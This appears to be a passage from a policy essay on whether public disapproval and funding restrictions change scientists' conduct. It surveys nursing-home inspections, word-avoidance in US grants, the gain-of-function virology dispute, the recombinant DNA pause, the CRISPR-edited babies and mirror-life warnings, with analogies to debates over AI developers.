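This is the only one of these studies that compares different ways of expressing disapproval, so it is especially relevant to the argument over AI developers. It suggests that Miller's plan for months of ostracism could make conduct worse, and that even a friendlier critic may achieve nothing without a working relationship with the laboratory. A safety evaluator whom a company invites back for every new model has such a relationship, unlike a stranger who insults its engineers online.

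But Makkai and Braithwaite compared teams that already held these attitudes, so other differences between the teams or the homes they inspected could explain the result. Inspectors who regularly visited badly run homes may have become hostile because of what they saw. A hostile team may also have searched harder for faults on its next visit, making compliance appear to fall even if the home had not changed.

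Inspectors could also threaten a home with legal consequences. In a related study, *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence*, Makkai and Braithwaite (1994) used interviews with the directors of 410 homes inspected between 1988 and 1990 and found partial support for the idea that heads of small organisations comply better when they expect inspectors to catch violations. Perhaps reintegrative teams were simply better at convincing directors that somebody would check.

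### Disfavoured words in American grants

Half of the researchers in Kempner's survey said they had removed sensitive words from grant applications. Since 2025, researchers have been able to look for the same behaviour in the grants themselves. President Donald Trump issued executive orders against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. According to Medthority (2025), the orders required agencies to end "equity-related" grants as far as the law allowed.

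The orders did not explicitly ban any words, and the White House told reporters that it had not made a list (Michigan Public, 2025). But the Spokesman-Recorder (2025) found that the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, was using software to flag proposals with certain terms for further scrutiny. Faculty at the University of Southern California and elsewhere circulated their own lists of words to avoid. The NIH has a similar tool, but its employees said in Government Executive's *‘Highly problematic for a thousand reasons’* (2026) that nobody had given them the list of terms. Researchers who don't know which words will draw scrutiny have a reason to avoid more of them.

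Researchers at Harvard Medical School analysed the abstracts of 17,701 NIH grants awarded in 2024 and 2025. BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* reports that words associated with diversity became 25% less common between January 2024 and June 2025. The largest drop, from 11.1 to 5.4 per 1,000 words, came between October and November 2024, before Trump took office. The NIH normally takes months to review an application, so few of the scientists who received grants that November could have written their proposals after his election. Some may have edited their abstracts at the last minute, and the agency may also have awarded a different mix of grants that month.

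The news site Grist counted NSF grants that mentioned "climate change" in their titles or abstracts. There were 889 in 2023 and 148 in 2025, a fall of 83% (Grist gives 77%, which does not match its own counts). Over the same period, "extreme weather" became more common. Some scientists had apparently described their work in different terms, but the NSF had also approved fewer climate projects. A count of successful grants cannot show how much each change contributed to the fall, because it omits proposals that the agency rejected or that discouraged scientists never wrote.

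Another possible cause is that scientists have started to write proposals with AI. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) describes a study of 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 NSF and NIH awards from 2021 to 2025. According to the study, scientists' use of language models had risen sharply since 2023 and had made proposals more generic. This could change how often many words appear, but it doesn't obviously explain why scientists would replace "climate change" with "extreme weather".

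A better design compares scientists who saw the same political signal but had different amounts to lose. In *Science under Threat*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) studied how economists responded to the release of a government "blacklist" of words in early 2025. Economists at universities that relied heavily on NSF money sharply reduced their use of the listed words in sensitive contexts, especially when writing about gender, race and the environment. Rohner and colleagues attribute this to career incentives. Universities that depend on the NSF may also differ in other ways, but a general rise in AI writing or a change of fashion would not easily explain why the drop coincided with the list's release.

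Scientists' comments to reporters also suggest that money mattered more than shame. One who spoke anonymously to Michigan Public felt safe using the words but worried that "we might not get the funding". In accounts relayed by Medthority, some medical researchers said they had censored themselves to improve their chances, and others said NIH officials had told them to remove the language. Following an official's instruction is closer to obeying a rule than to responding to stigma. As in Kempner's survey, a scientist who drops a word may still do the same research.

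### Selection, timing and money

In most of these studies, the people who changed their behavior depended on those who disapproved of it. Academics avoided tainted topics more than company scientists did, nursing homes responded to inspectors they had a relationship with, and economists stopped using certain words when their universities needed the NSF's money. The agreement between these studies is some evidence for the pattern, because they used different records and comparison groups. It also fits Link and Phelan's view that a label has little effect unless powerful people act on it.

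The threat of punishment could also explain this pattern. Institutions can most easily punish the people who depend on them, so those people might have changed their behaviour just as much under a penalty that carried no moral judgement. The sexual misconduct study comes closest to isolating the effect of disapproval, but it measures how other people treated the accused, not whether the accused behaved better. Isolating this effect in AI would require a laboratory whose reputation changed while its funding, legal duties and technical prospects stayed the same. Such cases are rare because a scandal large enough to damage a laboratory's reputation usually also attracts regulators and worries investors.

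Selection could bias the results in either direction. Scandals do not occur at random, and Azoulay and colleagues found that active fields lost 14% of their citations after a retraction, compared with 3% in less active ones. A study of only famous scandals would therefore overestimate the usual damage. But scientists who abandon an idea before publishing anything leave no paper or grant to count, so the records omit some of the people whom disapproval affected most.

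None of the studies established how much of the condemned activity moved elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues could not tell which topics gained the citations that tainted fields lost.

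## The dispute over gain-of-function research on viruses

Most studies of scandals and funding rules follow researchers for only a few years. Virologists and their critics have argued over "gain-of-function" research since 2011, long enough to show how the meaning of a label can change and how researchers respond. This dispute is also more like the dispute over AI than a retraction is, because the critics fear a catastrophe rather than false results.

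### An ordinary term in genetics

Geneticists use "gain of function" for a mutation that strengthens a trait or adds a new one. Warmbrod, Montague and Gronvall (2021), in *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, give the uncontroversial example of a mutation that doubles the rate at which a microbe breaks down a substance. Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale (2023), in *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments*, describe how such experiments helped to show that genes are made of DNA and to explain the role of certain genes in cancer. Scientists also make synthetic insulin by giving cells the ability to produce it.

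Taken literally, the term "gain-of-function research" covers most of microbiology. Any experiment in which microbes evolve may give them a new ability, and Warmbrod and colleagues point out that even cells growing in a dish can mutate. Very few of these experiments could start a pandemic, and much of the dispute has been about how to identify those few and what to call them.

### The two bird flu papers

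In the early 2000s, the H5N1 strain of bird flu killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, wanted to know which genetic changes might let it spread, so that health agencies could watch for them in wild viruses. Each team produced a virus that could spread between ferrets.

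News of the work came out in late 2011, before either paper was published, and the language was alarming from the start. Fouchier reportedly called his virus one of the most dangerous viruses anyone could make. In January 2012 the New York Times published an editorial titled "An Engineered Doomsday". Some of the alarm arose because many people mistakenly believed that the virus killed ferrets that caught it through the air. Fouchier later explained that none of those ferrets had died.

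The frightening word at this stage was "doomsday." According to Warmbrod and colleagues, "gain of function" entered science policy as a name for the two bird flu projects. The technical phrase sounded much milder than the headlines. It later became an insult because of its association with the work it described.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, examined both papers. In December 2011 it recommended publishing the general findings without the details needed to repeat the work, because it feared that an attacker could use them to make a weapon. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers and hearing more from the researchers, the board voted unanimously to let Kawaoka publish in full and 12 to 6 to let Fouchier do so. Both papers appeared in full that year.

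Meanwhile, in January 2012, 39 flu scientists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, had announced a 60-day moratorium on research that might help H5N1 spread among mammals. Warmbrod and colleagues say it lasted more than eight months, while The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* calls it year-long. A year is closer, because the signatories did not announce its end until January 2013. Even then, scientists in the United States or with American funding had to wait for the US government to settle its rules before resuming.

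No law or funder had ordered the scientists to stop, so the moratorium is the best evidence in this history that condemnation can halt research without a formal penalty. But the pause was a way to protect the research as well as a concession to its critics. The signatories defended the work, and said they needed time to explain its benefits and to let governments and other organisations discuss it. They probably also expected that somebody would make them stop if they didn't.

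The moratorium was fairly easy to keep because it applied to one virus and one kind of change, so each signatory knew what to stop doing. The field was also small enough for its leading figures to sign a single letter, and a laboratory that paused did not risk losing customers to a commercial rival. The work resumed under stricter conditions, as several agencies had updated their guidance to recommend more secure laboratories for H5N1 research, staff vaccination, or both.

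### Rival statements and a funding pause

In 2014, a series of accidents revived the argument. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the leading US public health agency, were exposed to anthrax. The CDC also sent out a dangerous strain of flu by mistake, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a cold room at the NIH.

In July 2014, a group of scientists and public health experts called the Cambridge Working Group asked for a halt to experiments that create "potential pandemic pathogens" until somebody had measured the risks and benefits and compared them with those of safer methods. It suggested modeling the discussion on Asilomar, the 1975 meeting where biologists agreed on rules for genetic engineering. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that researchers could study dangerous pathogens safely and that public health depended on such research.

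The Cambridge Working Group's statement severely criticized a type of experiment but did not call for anyone to shun the people who did it, and it set out conditions under which the work could resume. In John Braithwaite's terms, this was closer to reintegrative shaming than to stigma, and virologists on both sides went on meeting and publishing together. The group's wording also helped, because "potential pandemic pathogen" conveys the danger more clearly than "gain of function", which could mean almost anything.

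In October, the White House stopped funding new studies that could make three viruses more dangerous: influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe lung diseases. MPR News' *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014) reported that the White House also asked everyone already doing such work to stop voluntarily. Newsday noted that the request also covered scientists without federal money, and that studies of naturally occurring viruses were largely unaffected.

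Accounts differ on what prompted the pause. Warmbrod and colleagues blame the accidents, and stress that these were unrelated to the paused research. MPR News says the pause followed the long controversy over bird flu. Both explanations are plausible. An anthrax accident is not in itself a reason to stop flu research, so the controversy may have led officials to focus on flu once they were worried about laboratories in general.

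The government used the term "gain of function" without adding "dangerous", but defined it narrowly. According to CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*, it meant research that made one of the three viruses better at causing disease or at spreading among mammals through respiratory droplets. The NIH's director, Francis Collins, defended the studies in the statement announcing the pause, saying they helped scientists understand infections and judge which viruses might cause a pandemic, though their risks needed more study. Scientists thus temporarily lost funding, but their main funder took care not to stigmatize them.

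The pause initially stopped 21 projects, by the NIH's count, and the agency later exempted ten of them, including work to develop mice for testing MERS treatments. Nearly half of the projects turned out not to need halting, which supports the complaint that the category was too broad. But officials corrected much of the error by looking at individual projects. The other eleven remained on hold for up to three years.

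The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began reviewing proposed research before funding it. The new policy mostly replaced the term "gain of function" with "potential pandemic pathogens". Warmbrod and colleagues prefer the newer term because it names what people are afraid of, the release of a pathogen that could cause widespread harm. The review covered only research that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) conducted or paid for.

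In early 2019, news broke that reviewers had approved proposals from both Kawaoka's and Fouchier's groups. The two best-known targets of the label had therefore stayed in the field for more than seven years after the first headlines, and had stopped work only when their peers agreed to stop or when the American government withheld money. But the study of retractions and eminence by Jin and colleagues suggests that eminent scientists may be unusually hard to drive out. Less famous virologists and their students may have chosen safer subjects without telling anyone.

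### From description to accusation

After COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, China, people began using "gain of function" to suggest that somebody might have caused the pandemic. The NIH had helped fund research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. At a Senate hearing in May 2021, Senator Rand Paul accused Anthony Fauci, the head of the NIH's infectious disease institute, of funding gain-of-function research there. Fauci replied that the NIH had never done so.

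Fauci relied on the narrow definition of gain-of-function research in government policy, while Paul used a broader one closer to the ordinary meaning of the words. Virologists also disagreed about what counted. Warmbrod and colleagues describe a 2015 paper on a hybrid of a bat coronavirus and the SARS virus. Some people called the work gain-of-function research because the hybrid was new, while others said the hybrid was too similar to the original to count. Ralph Baric, a leading coronavirus researcher, had argued that some studies of how coronaviruses spread should not count, because SARS was already adapted to humans.

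A scientist accused of doing gain-of-function research could therefore sincerely deny it, and critics could just as sincerely call the denial a lie. This is a serious weakness in a label. In 2012, everyone knew what Fouchier and Kawaoka had done and disagreed about whether they should have. By 2021, people often argued more about whether a study counted as gain-of-function research than about how dangerous it had been.

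People could also simply accuse virologists without knowing how the pandemic began. Bahry (2023), in *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics*, argued that its origin was not known. Members of the Australasian Virology Society thought that the evidence favoured natural spread from animals, but recommended keeping an open mind. If the virus did come from animals, much of the anger at virologists was undeserved. But the pandemic would still have shown how much damage an escaped virus could do, which is a good reason to be careful with risky experiments.

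In January 2023, 156 virologists published an appeal, *Virology under the Microscope* (Goodrum and colleagues, 2023). They wrote that a small but vocal group had mixed up legitimate questions about safety with uncertainty about COVID-19's origin, which often led to "ill-informed condemnation of virology". Their Australasian colleagues' *Statement in Support of* the appeal objected to treating gain-of-function research as synonymous with "high-risk or nefarious activity". Casadevall and colleagues observed the same year that the phrase "gain of function" had acquired a negative connotation in experimental biology.

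Bahry answered that virologists were partly responsible for the public's distrust. He thought that they had played down the possibility of a laboratory leak too early, that some now denied ever having dismissed it, and that virologists exaggerated the benefits of the riskiest work. His criticism shows why virologists who defend the broad term "gain-of-function" by citing insulin and the discovery of DNA can seem to be avoiding questions about bird flu.

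These appeals show that virologists felt stigmatised, and some also reported threats and harassment, but they are weak evidence of whether anyone changed their research. Better evidence came in October 2023, when the New York Times reported that the dispute had discouraged American virus research and that funding was becoming scarce for scientists who collected or altered dangerous pathogens. The US Agency for International Development had by then ended a $125 million programme whose purpose was to find unknown viruses in wild animals, not to enhance them. Critics had other objections to the programme, such as the danger that collectors would infect themselves, so its end does not prove that the label had spread. But it is what one would expect if distrust spreads to related work, as Azoulay and colleagues found it does after fraud.

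Newspaper interviews are a weaker source than Joanna Kempner's survey of NIH grant holders, because reporters look for people with a story to tell. But in both, scientists worried most about funding.

### From the 2024 policy to the 2025 order

In May 2024 President Joe Biden's administration published a broader policy. Its title referred to "dual use research of concern" and "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" and, like that of the 2017 policy, avoided the disputed phrase "gain of function". The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a longstanding critic of risky research who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, considered the policy too weak, though he concedes in *Headwinds and harm* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) that it improved safety a little.

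The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Donald Trump signed an order against "dangerous gain-of-function research". The word "dangerous" was meant to separate harmful work from the rest, but the order also brought back "gain-of-function", a label that officials had twice tried to retire. On 7 May, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that the order's definitions replaced NIH's version of the 2024 policy and that the agency would accept no more applications for such research.

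In a further notice in June, NIH (2025) said it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function projects in "countries of concern" and in foreign countries without adequate oversight, and suspend the others. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the suspension was to last until the government had put a new policy into practice.

The agency then had to decide which projects the order covered. Staff at its infectious disease institute listed projects that might qualify, assessed them, and removed some that they thought did not. In a statement that OncoDaily reposted as *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the NIH called this assessment inappropriate. Matthew Memoli, its principal deputy director, ordered the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

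According to the Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis (TB), the NIH suspended more than 40 awards, and Memoli flagged another 172 for possible suspension in a letter to the White House. If the agency had suspended them all, the total would have exceeded 210, about ten times the number that the 2014 pause first stopped. At least 22 of the suspended awards concerned TB, and many of these funded basic research on the bacterium that causes it.

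The TB projects are the strongest evidence that the label harmed useful work. TB kills more than a million people a year, and the bacterium that causes it is unrelated to bird flu or coronaviruses. A TB project could be dangerous if, for example, it produced a strain that drugs could not treat. But when staff with the relevant knowledge tried to distinguish such projects from harmless ones, their superiors told them not to, even though the 2014 exemptions had come from this kind of judgement.

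Researchers had little choice about stopping, but they could protest. In July 2025, the signatories of a letter led by the American Society for Microbiology said they were "alarmed" by the suspension of dozens of grants, including some for research long recognised as essential to public health. They added that the suspended work was already closely scrutinised. The signatories had an interest in the outcome, and research can be essential without being safe. Still, the number of suspended TB projects gives their complaint more weight than the general appeals of 2023 had.

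### The ban of July 2026

Trump's order had given officials 120 days to write a replacement policy, but they took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, forbids federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and requires a special review of research that might turn out to be dangerous. Eight days later, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya presented it in the agency's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) as the first explicit prohibition of such work.

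| Measure | What it applied to | Changes of concern |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' moratorium, 2012 | H5N1 bird flu | Spreading more easily among mammals |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Causing more disease, or spreading more easily among mammals through respiratory droplets |
| Funding ban, 2026 | Any microbe or biological toxin that can harm people, animals, plants, food, materials or the environment | Any of seven, including greater harm, easier spread, resistance to treatment and a wider range of hosts, if serious consequences for society could follow |

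The last condition in the table is supposed to keep the ban from covering most of microbiology. But the policy's examples of serious consequences include a surge in hospital admissions that overwhelms the health system and trade losses in an important farm product, so a study of a wheat disease could qualify. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes this breadth. He notes that most of the seven changes come from a respected 2004 report, and argues that no list can anticipate every dangerous experiment. He has a point, since a list of three viruses would have missed a new virus that was just as dangerous.

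It is hard to tell forbidden research from research that only needs a review. The policy bans work with a "substantial risk" of producing one of the seven changes and requires a review for work that "could potentially" produce one, which seems to require a likelihood that experts would consider more than trivial. It gives no number for either threshold. Under the policy, the government may fund potentially dangerous research after a review, but the required safety plan is not a way to allow such research. Presumably, scientists must redesign a project until the danger is gone, but a nervous university could easily read this as a ban.

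SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the rules' vague wording would cause confusion. ASM objected that the policy "broadly defines several categories of research". Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the consultant Brenna Doran asked what gap in the existing safeguards another committee would fill.

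Suppose a scientist wants to study how a common bacterium becomes resistant to a drug, and is not sure whether the project is potentially dangerous. She must state her view in writing. If she says that it may be, she and a university committee must analyze its risks and benefits in writing before she applies for funding. If the funder is interested, she and the committee must then write a fuller assessment and a safety plan, and a national review body has up to 90 days, or longer if needed, to make a recommendation.

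If a scientist says that her project is harmless and turns out to be wrong, she and her university may lose funding and be barred from federal life sciences money for up to five years. The national body may audit up to a quarter of these statements each year. If it did so at random and at the full rate, a scientist who made one such statement a year would have a 76% chance of at least one audit within five years. Most audits would presumably find nothing wrong, but a cautious scientist may prefer to propose a different study. The original study would then be missing from counts of suspended grants, even though no official had rejected it.

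Supporters could reply that the policy is meant to make scientists hesitate. Wain-Hobson praises it for making the scientists in charge of a project responsible, because they know the work best. That is a good argument when the scientist who hesitates was about to do something dangerous, but the policy does more harm than good if most of those who hesitate were not planning anything dangerous. Nobody can yet tell which is happening. One passage of the policy sets a deadline of mid-November 2026 for agencies' guidance to universities, and another sets a deadline of mid-January 2027 for departmental guidance. The suspensions of 2025 remain in force until the guidance and the review system exist.

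Researchers who want to continue could look for other funding, but the government has tried to make that difficult. Universities with federal life sciences funding must report dangerous or potentially dangerous work that somebody else pays for. The government strongly encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar controls but doesn't require them to, and it warns that refusal may count against them later. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law. The policy also doesn't restrict purely computational research unless it involves a foreign entity of concern, so some scientists may move from the laboratory to the computer. That could reduce risk, because a simulated virus can't infect anybody, although a published design might help somebody make a real one.

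Both supporters and opponents of the new US policy have dropped the word "dangerous" when describing the research it targets. A US government editorial published by VOA refers to "dangerous" research in its text, but its title is *U.S. Ends Gain of Function Research*, which read literally would include engineering microbes to make insulin. The infection-control director Shahbaz Salehi, who opposes the ban, told Infection Control Today that "completely ending funding for gain-of-function studies" would weaken the defence against epidemics, but the policy does not end all such funding. Leaving the word out makes the policy sound broader, so supporters can present it as a bigger victory and opponents as a bigger loss.

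Wain-Hobson insists that the controversy was always about dangerous gain-of-function research and accuses his opponents of confusing this with gain-of-function research in general. This is a fair account of what critics feared but not of what people said, because the government itself announced a pause on "gain-of-function" research in 2014. The accusation against Fauci also persists. *Fauci Hearing Brings Renewed Scrutiny to Risky Gain-of-Function Research* (Zdan, 2026) reports that he appeared before a Senate committee on 29 July 2026, the day after the NIH announced the ban.

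### A needed review or a penalty on useful work

People who approve of the label's effects say that it forced virologists to accept a risk review that they should have had all along. The early record supports this view. The biosecurity board saw the bird flu papers only after both teams had finished their experiments, when the only remaining question was what to publish. By the end of 2017, the government was reviewing the riskiest proposals before paying for them, laboratories had stricter guidance, and the pause had led to a formal analysis of risks and benefits. The accidents of 2014 contributed to these changes by making officials receptive, but critics had already prepared a specific demand by then.

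It is harder to say whether the review made anyone safer, because no one can observe a pandemic that was prevented. The label had led to the review, but the review approved the projects that had started the controversy, which was not the result critics of the research wanted. The reviewers may have found that better precautions had made the work acceptable, or they may have been too lenient.

The opposing view is that the label was too vague from the beginning and punished useful research. The ten exemptions and the suspended TB projects support the claim that it punished useful research. But the label did not have to be vague. The researchers' moratorium and the funding pause both gave it a short definition, and under the pause officials could release projects they had stopped by mistake. The worst problems came in 2025, when a broad definition was combined with an instruction to include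 anything that might fit it.

How much useful research the restrictions have prevented depends on what the riskiest experiments contribute, which is still in dispute. Wain-Hobson challenges his opponents to name one diagnostic test, drug or vaccine that came from dangerous gain-of-function work. Warmbrod and colleagues mention the yellow fever vaccine, but scientists made that by weakening a virus, so it does not meet his challenge. Their better example is surveillance, since the bird flu studies identified mutations that now serve as warnings when they appear in wild viruses. That is a benefit, but it is neither a drug nor a vaccine, and Bahry is right that advocates sometimes claim more. The TB projects are different because most of their value does not depend on making anything more dangerous.

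A campaign against AI "capabilities research" would have the same problem of definition. Almost any advance in machine learning makes some system better at something, just as almost any experiment in microbiology may give a microbe a new ability. A company could truthfully say that a medical imaging tool is capabilities research, and that the company's critics therefore want to ban medical imaging. The flu researchers of 2012 knew what they had agreed to stop because the moratorium named a virus and a change to it. A comparable demand in AI would name a type of system and something developers should not yet do with it.

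Criticism alone changed virologists' behaviour least. The 39 signatories of the 2012 moratorium paused their work for about a year and then resumed it. The government, which controlled the grants, imposed the later halts, and most of the affected scientists appear to have waited, applied for exemptions or protested. Nobody has published a count of those who switched subjects, took private money or moved abroad.

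## Recombinant DNA, heritable genome editing and mirror bacteria

In three other cases, biologists warned about work in their own field before most outsiders had heard of it, whereas the flu scientists who paused their work in 2012 were already under attack in the press. In 1974 molecular biologists asked one another to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In 2015 geneticists urged colleagues not to start pregnancies with genetically edited embryos, but less than four years later a scientist in China announced that he had done so. In 2024 biologists who had hoped to build a bacterium out of mirror-image molecules said that nobody should build one.

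### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who worked on tumour viruses at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. Within two years other scientists had made joining DNA much easier. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or for antibiotic resistance that they did not already carry. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria.

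The letter accused nobody. Its signatories included the inventors of the technique, who were asking themselves to stop too, so readers had little reason to suspect them of trying to hold back rivals. Berg later said that scientists everywhere had respected the pause, and historians know of no clear breach. But nobody inspected laboratories. People believed the pause was respected because few groups had the necessary skill, and those groups exchanged enzymes and bacterial strains and generally heard what the others were doing. The pause also lasted only about seven months.

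In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with precautions. Experiments that seemed riskier required more secure laboratories, and a few experiments stayed off limits. Participants also agreed to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the NIH issued similar rules, which bound the scientists it funded.

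Scientists often cite the Asilomar meeting as proof that they can govern themselves. The historian Luis Campos describes it as "incredibly messy and human" in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and by Campos's account the participants started writing guidelines only after the lawyers present mentioned liability. If he is right, the scientists governed themselves partly because they feared being sued.

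In early 1977, a team in San Francisco broke the NIH's rules by using a ring of carrier DNA that the agency had not yet certified. The team was racing to clone the gene for insulin. It said it had destroyed the material, and most other scientists learned about it when *Science* reported it months later. By then, cloning the gene promised commercial as well as scientific rewards, because investors had founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

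The NIH began to relax the rules in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Scientists had found no sign of the feared epidemics, and tests suggested that tumour-virus DNA was less dangerous inside bacteria than outside them. There was also commercial pressure to relax the rules, so it is hard to say how much the safety evidence contributed. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later said publicly that he regretted it.

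Critics of Asilomar mostly object to what the participants did not discuss. The organisers confined the agenda to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. Campos adds that nobody spoke for the people the technology would affect. The narrow agenda probably helped the scientists reach agreement in four days, since they could settle safety questions with better equipment. It also left other people to raise the remaining questions. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT until a board of local citizens had examined them. The board let the work go ahead with extra safeguards, which suggests that scientists had less to fear from a wider discussion than many of them supposed.

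### The edited babies

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that a child carries the change and can pass it on. In March 2015, after the editing tool CRISPR had made this look feasible, one group of scientists called in *Nature* for a halt to such work, and another, which included Berg, wrote in *Science* to discourage any attempt to use it in patients. That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to proceed with use in patients until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed, but they did not call for a halt to laboratory research on embryos.

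The forbidden act, transferring an edited embryo into a womb, was easy to recognise. The conditions for lifting the ban were much vaguer. In 2017 the US National Academies said clinical trials might be acceptable in some circumstances, such as for a serious disease with no reasonable alternative. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, cited their report to support his plans.

In November 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. Their father was HIV-positive, but he could have had healthy children by established methods. No scientific body had detected the project before a journalist, Antonio Regalado, revealed it, using documents he had found in a Chinese registry of clinical trials. He Jiankui then released videos he had prepared.

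Scientists condemned the experiment within hours. More than 100 in China signed a statement calling it crazy. David Baltimore, who chaired the international summit that opened in Hong Kong two days later, called it irresponsible and a failure of self-regulation by scientists. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally, and convicted two of his colleagues. China then made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Because a prison sentence followed the public disgrace so closely, nobody can tell from this case how far disgrace alone would deter an imitator. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he also wanted to edit embryos for pregnancy, but held back after his country's health ministry called the idea premature.

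### One man or many

Newspapers and colleagues soon called He Jiankui a "rogue scientist". In January 2019 investigators in Guangdong province reported that he had organised the project privately, forged an ethical review and evaded supervision in pursuit of fame. Some of this was probably true, but he had told others about his plans.

Several American scientists had known of He Jiankui's work before he announced it. Matthew Porteus of Stanford said he had told He that he disapproved, and had assumed He would drop the idea. Stephen Quake, also of Stanford and once He's supervisor, had urged him to get proper ethical approval. According to emails obtained by the Associated Press, the Nobel laureate Craig Mello learned of the pregnancy months before the announcement. Mello objected to the experiment and asked not to be kept informed, but remained an adviser to He's company. Michael Deem, He's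 former doctoral supervisor at Rice University, told the Associated Press that he had been present when some of the parents gave their consent, though his lawyers later denied that he had taken part in the work. Stanford investigated its staff and cleared them, and Rice opened an inquiry into Deem.

Most of these men expressed their disapproval in private, as John Braithwaite's advice about keeping the offender close might seem to recommend. This failed because He Jiankui could ignore them without consequences. None of them warned the public or, as far as is known, the Chinese authorities. They owed him some confidentiality, and there was no international body to report him to. A scientist who raised the alarm might also have had to explain his own connection with the project.

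Portraying He as a rogue scientist therefore protected some people and institutions from harder questions. It did less to protect the field as a whole, because the scandal led to a new criminal law in China and an expert committee at the World Health Organization (WHO). Treating him as an aberration also allowed scientists to keep planning to do heritable genome editing properly. The organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemned his experiment, but said in the same closing statement that it was time to define a responsible pathway towards clinical trials. A few months later, 18 scientists and ethicists, including pioneers of CRISPR, called in *Nature* for a moratorium instead, which other leading scientists declined to support.

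By the end of 2025 nobody had credibly reported the birth of another edited child beyond the three from He's project, but commercial interest was putting that restraint under pressure. In the United States, the start-up Preventive had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, and said it would not attempt a pregnancy unless its research showed the method was safe. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, was openly pursuing the correction of inherited diseases in embryos. American spending laws still barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering clinical trials of embryo editing, though a company could look for a more permissive country. In May 2025 three organisations representing cell and gene therapy had asked for a ten-year international moratorium. Their members mostly develop treatments that make non-inherited changes to a patient's own cells, and another scandal over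 edited babies could harm that work.

### How the builders of mirror life changed their minds

Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands. Living things build their proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and their DNA from "right-handed" components. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, and *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) gives estimates of 10 to 30 years before anybody could.

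In 1992, after a team had made the first mirror-image protein, chemists at Purdue University warned that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life. Biologists paid little attention because the organisms seemed far off. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the NSF, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told Ornes. The NSF then funded a group to design and build mirror cells. Ireland puts the grant at $4 million, while Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* puts it at $3 million. Chinese, German and European funders supported related work.

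Glass recalls that the meeting in Virginia had no immunologist or specialist in infectious disease. Elsewhere, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, had begun to study the danger with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. In February 2022 he described his fears over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists with the same hope. By late 2023 a growing group of experts was trying to refute the hypothesis that mirror bacteria were dangerous. The group included Kate Adamala, who had shared the NSF grant. She told Ornes that she was embarrassed not to have seen the risk first.

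The result was a warning by 38 scientists in *Science* in December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), with a 299-page technical report. They argued that immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might fail to detect mirror bacteria. Viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them, and many microscopic predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could still grow, because some nutrients have no handedness. The scientists therefore could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species. They doubted that any safeguard would be enough, since a laboratory that had built a deliberately weakened mirror bacterium could fairly easily undo the weakening.

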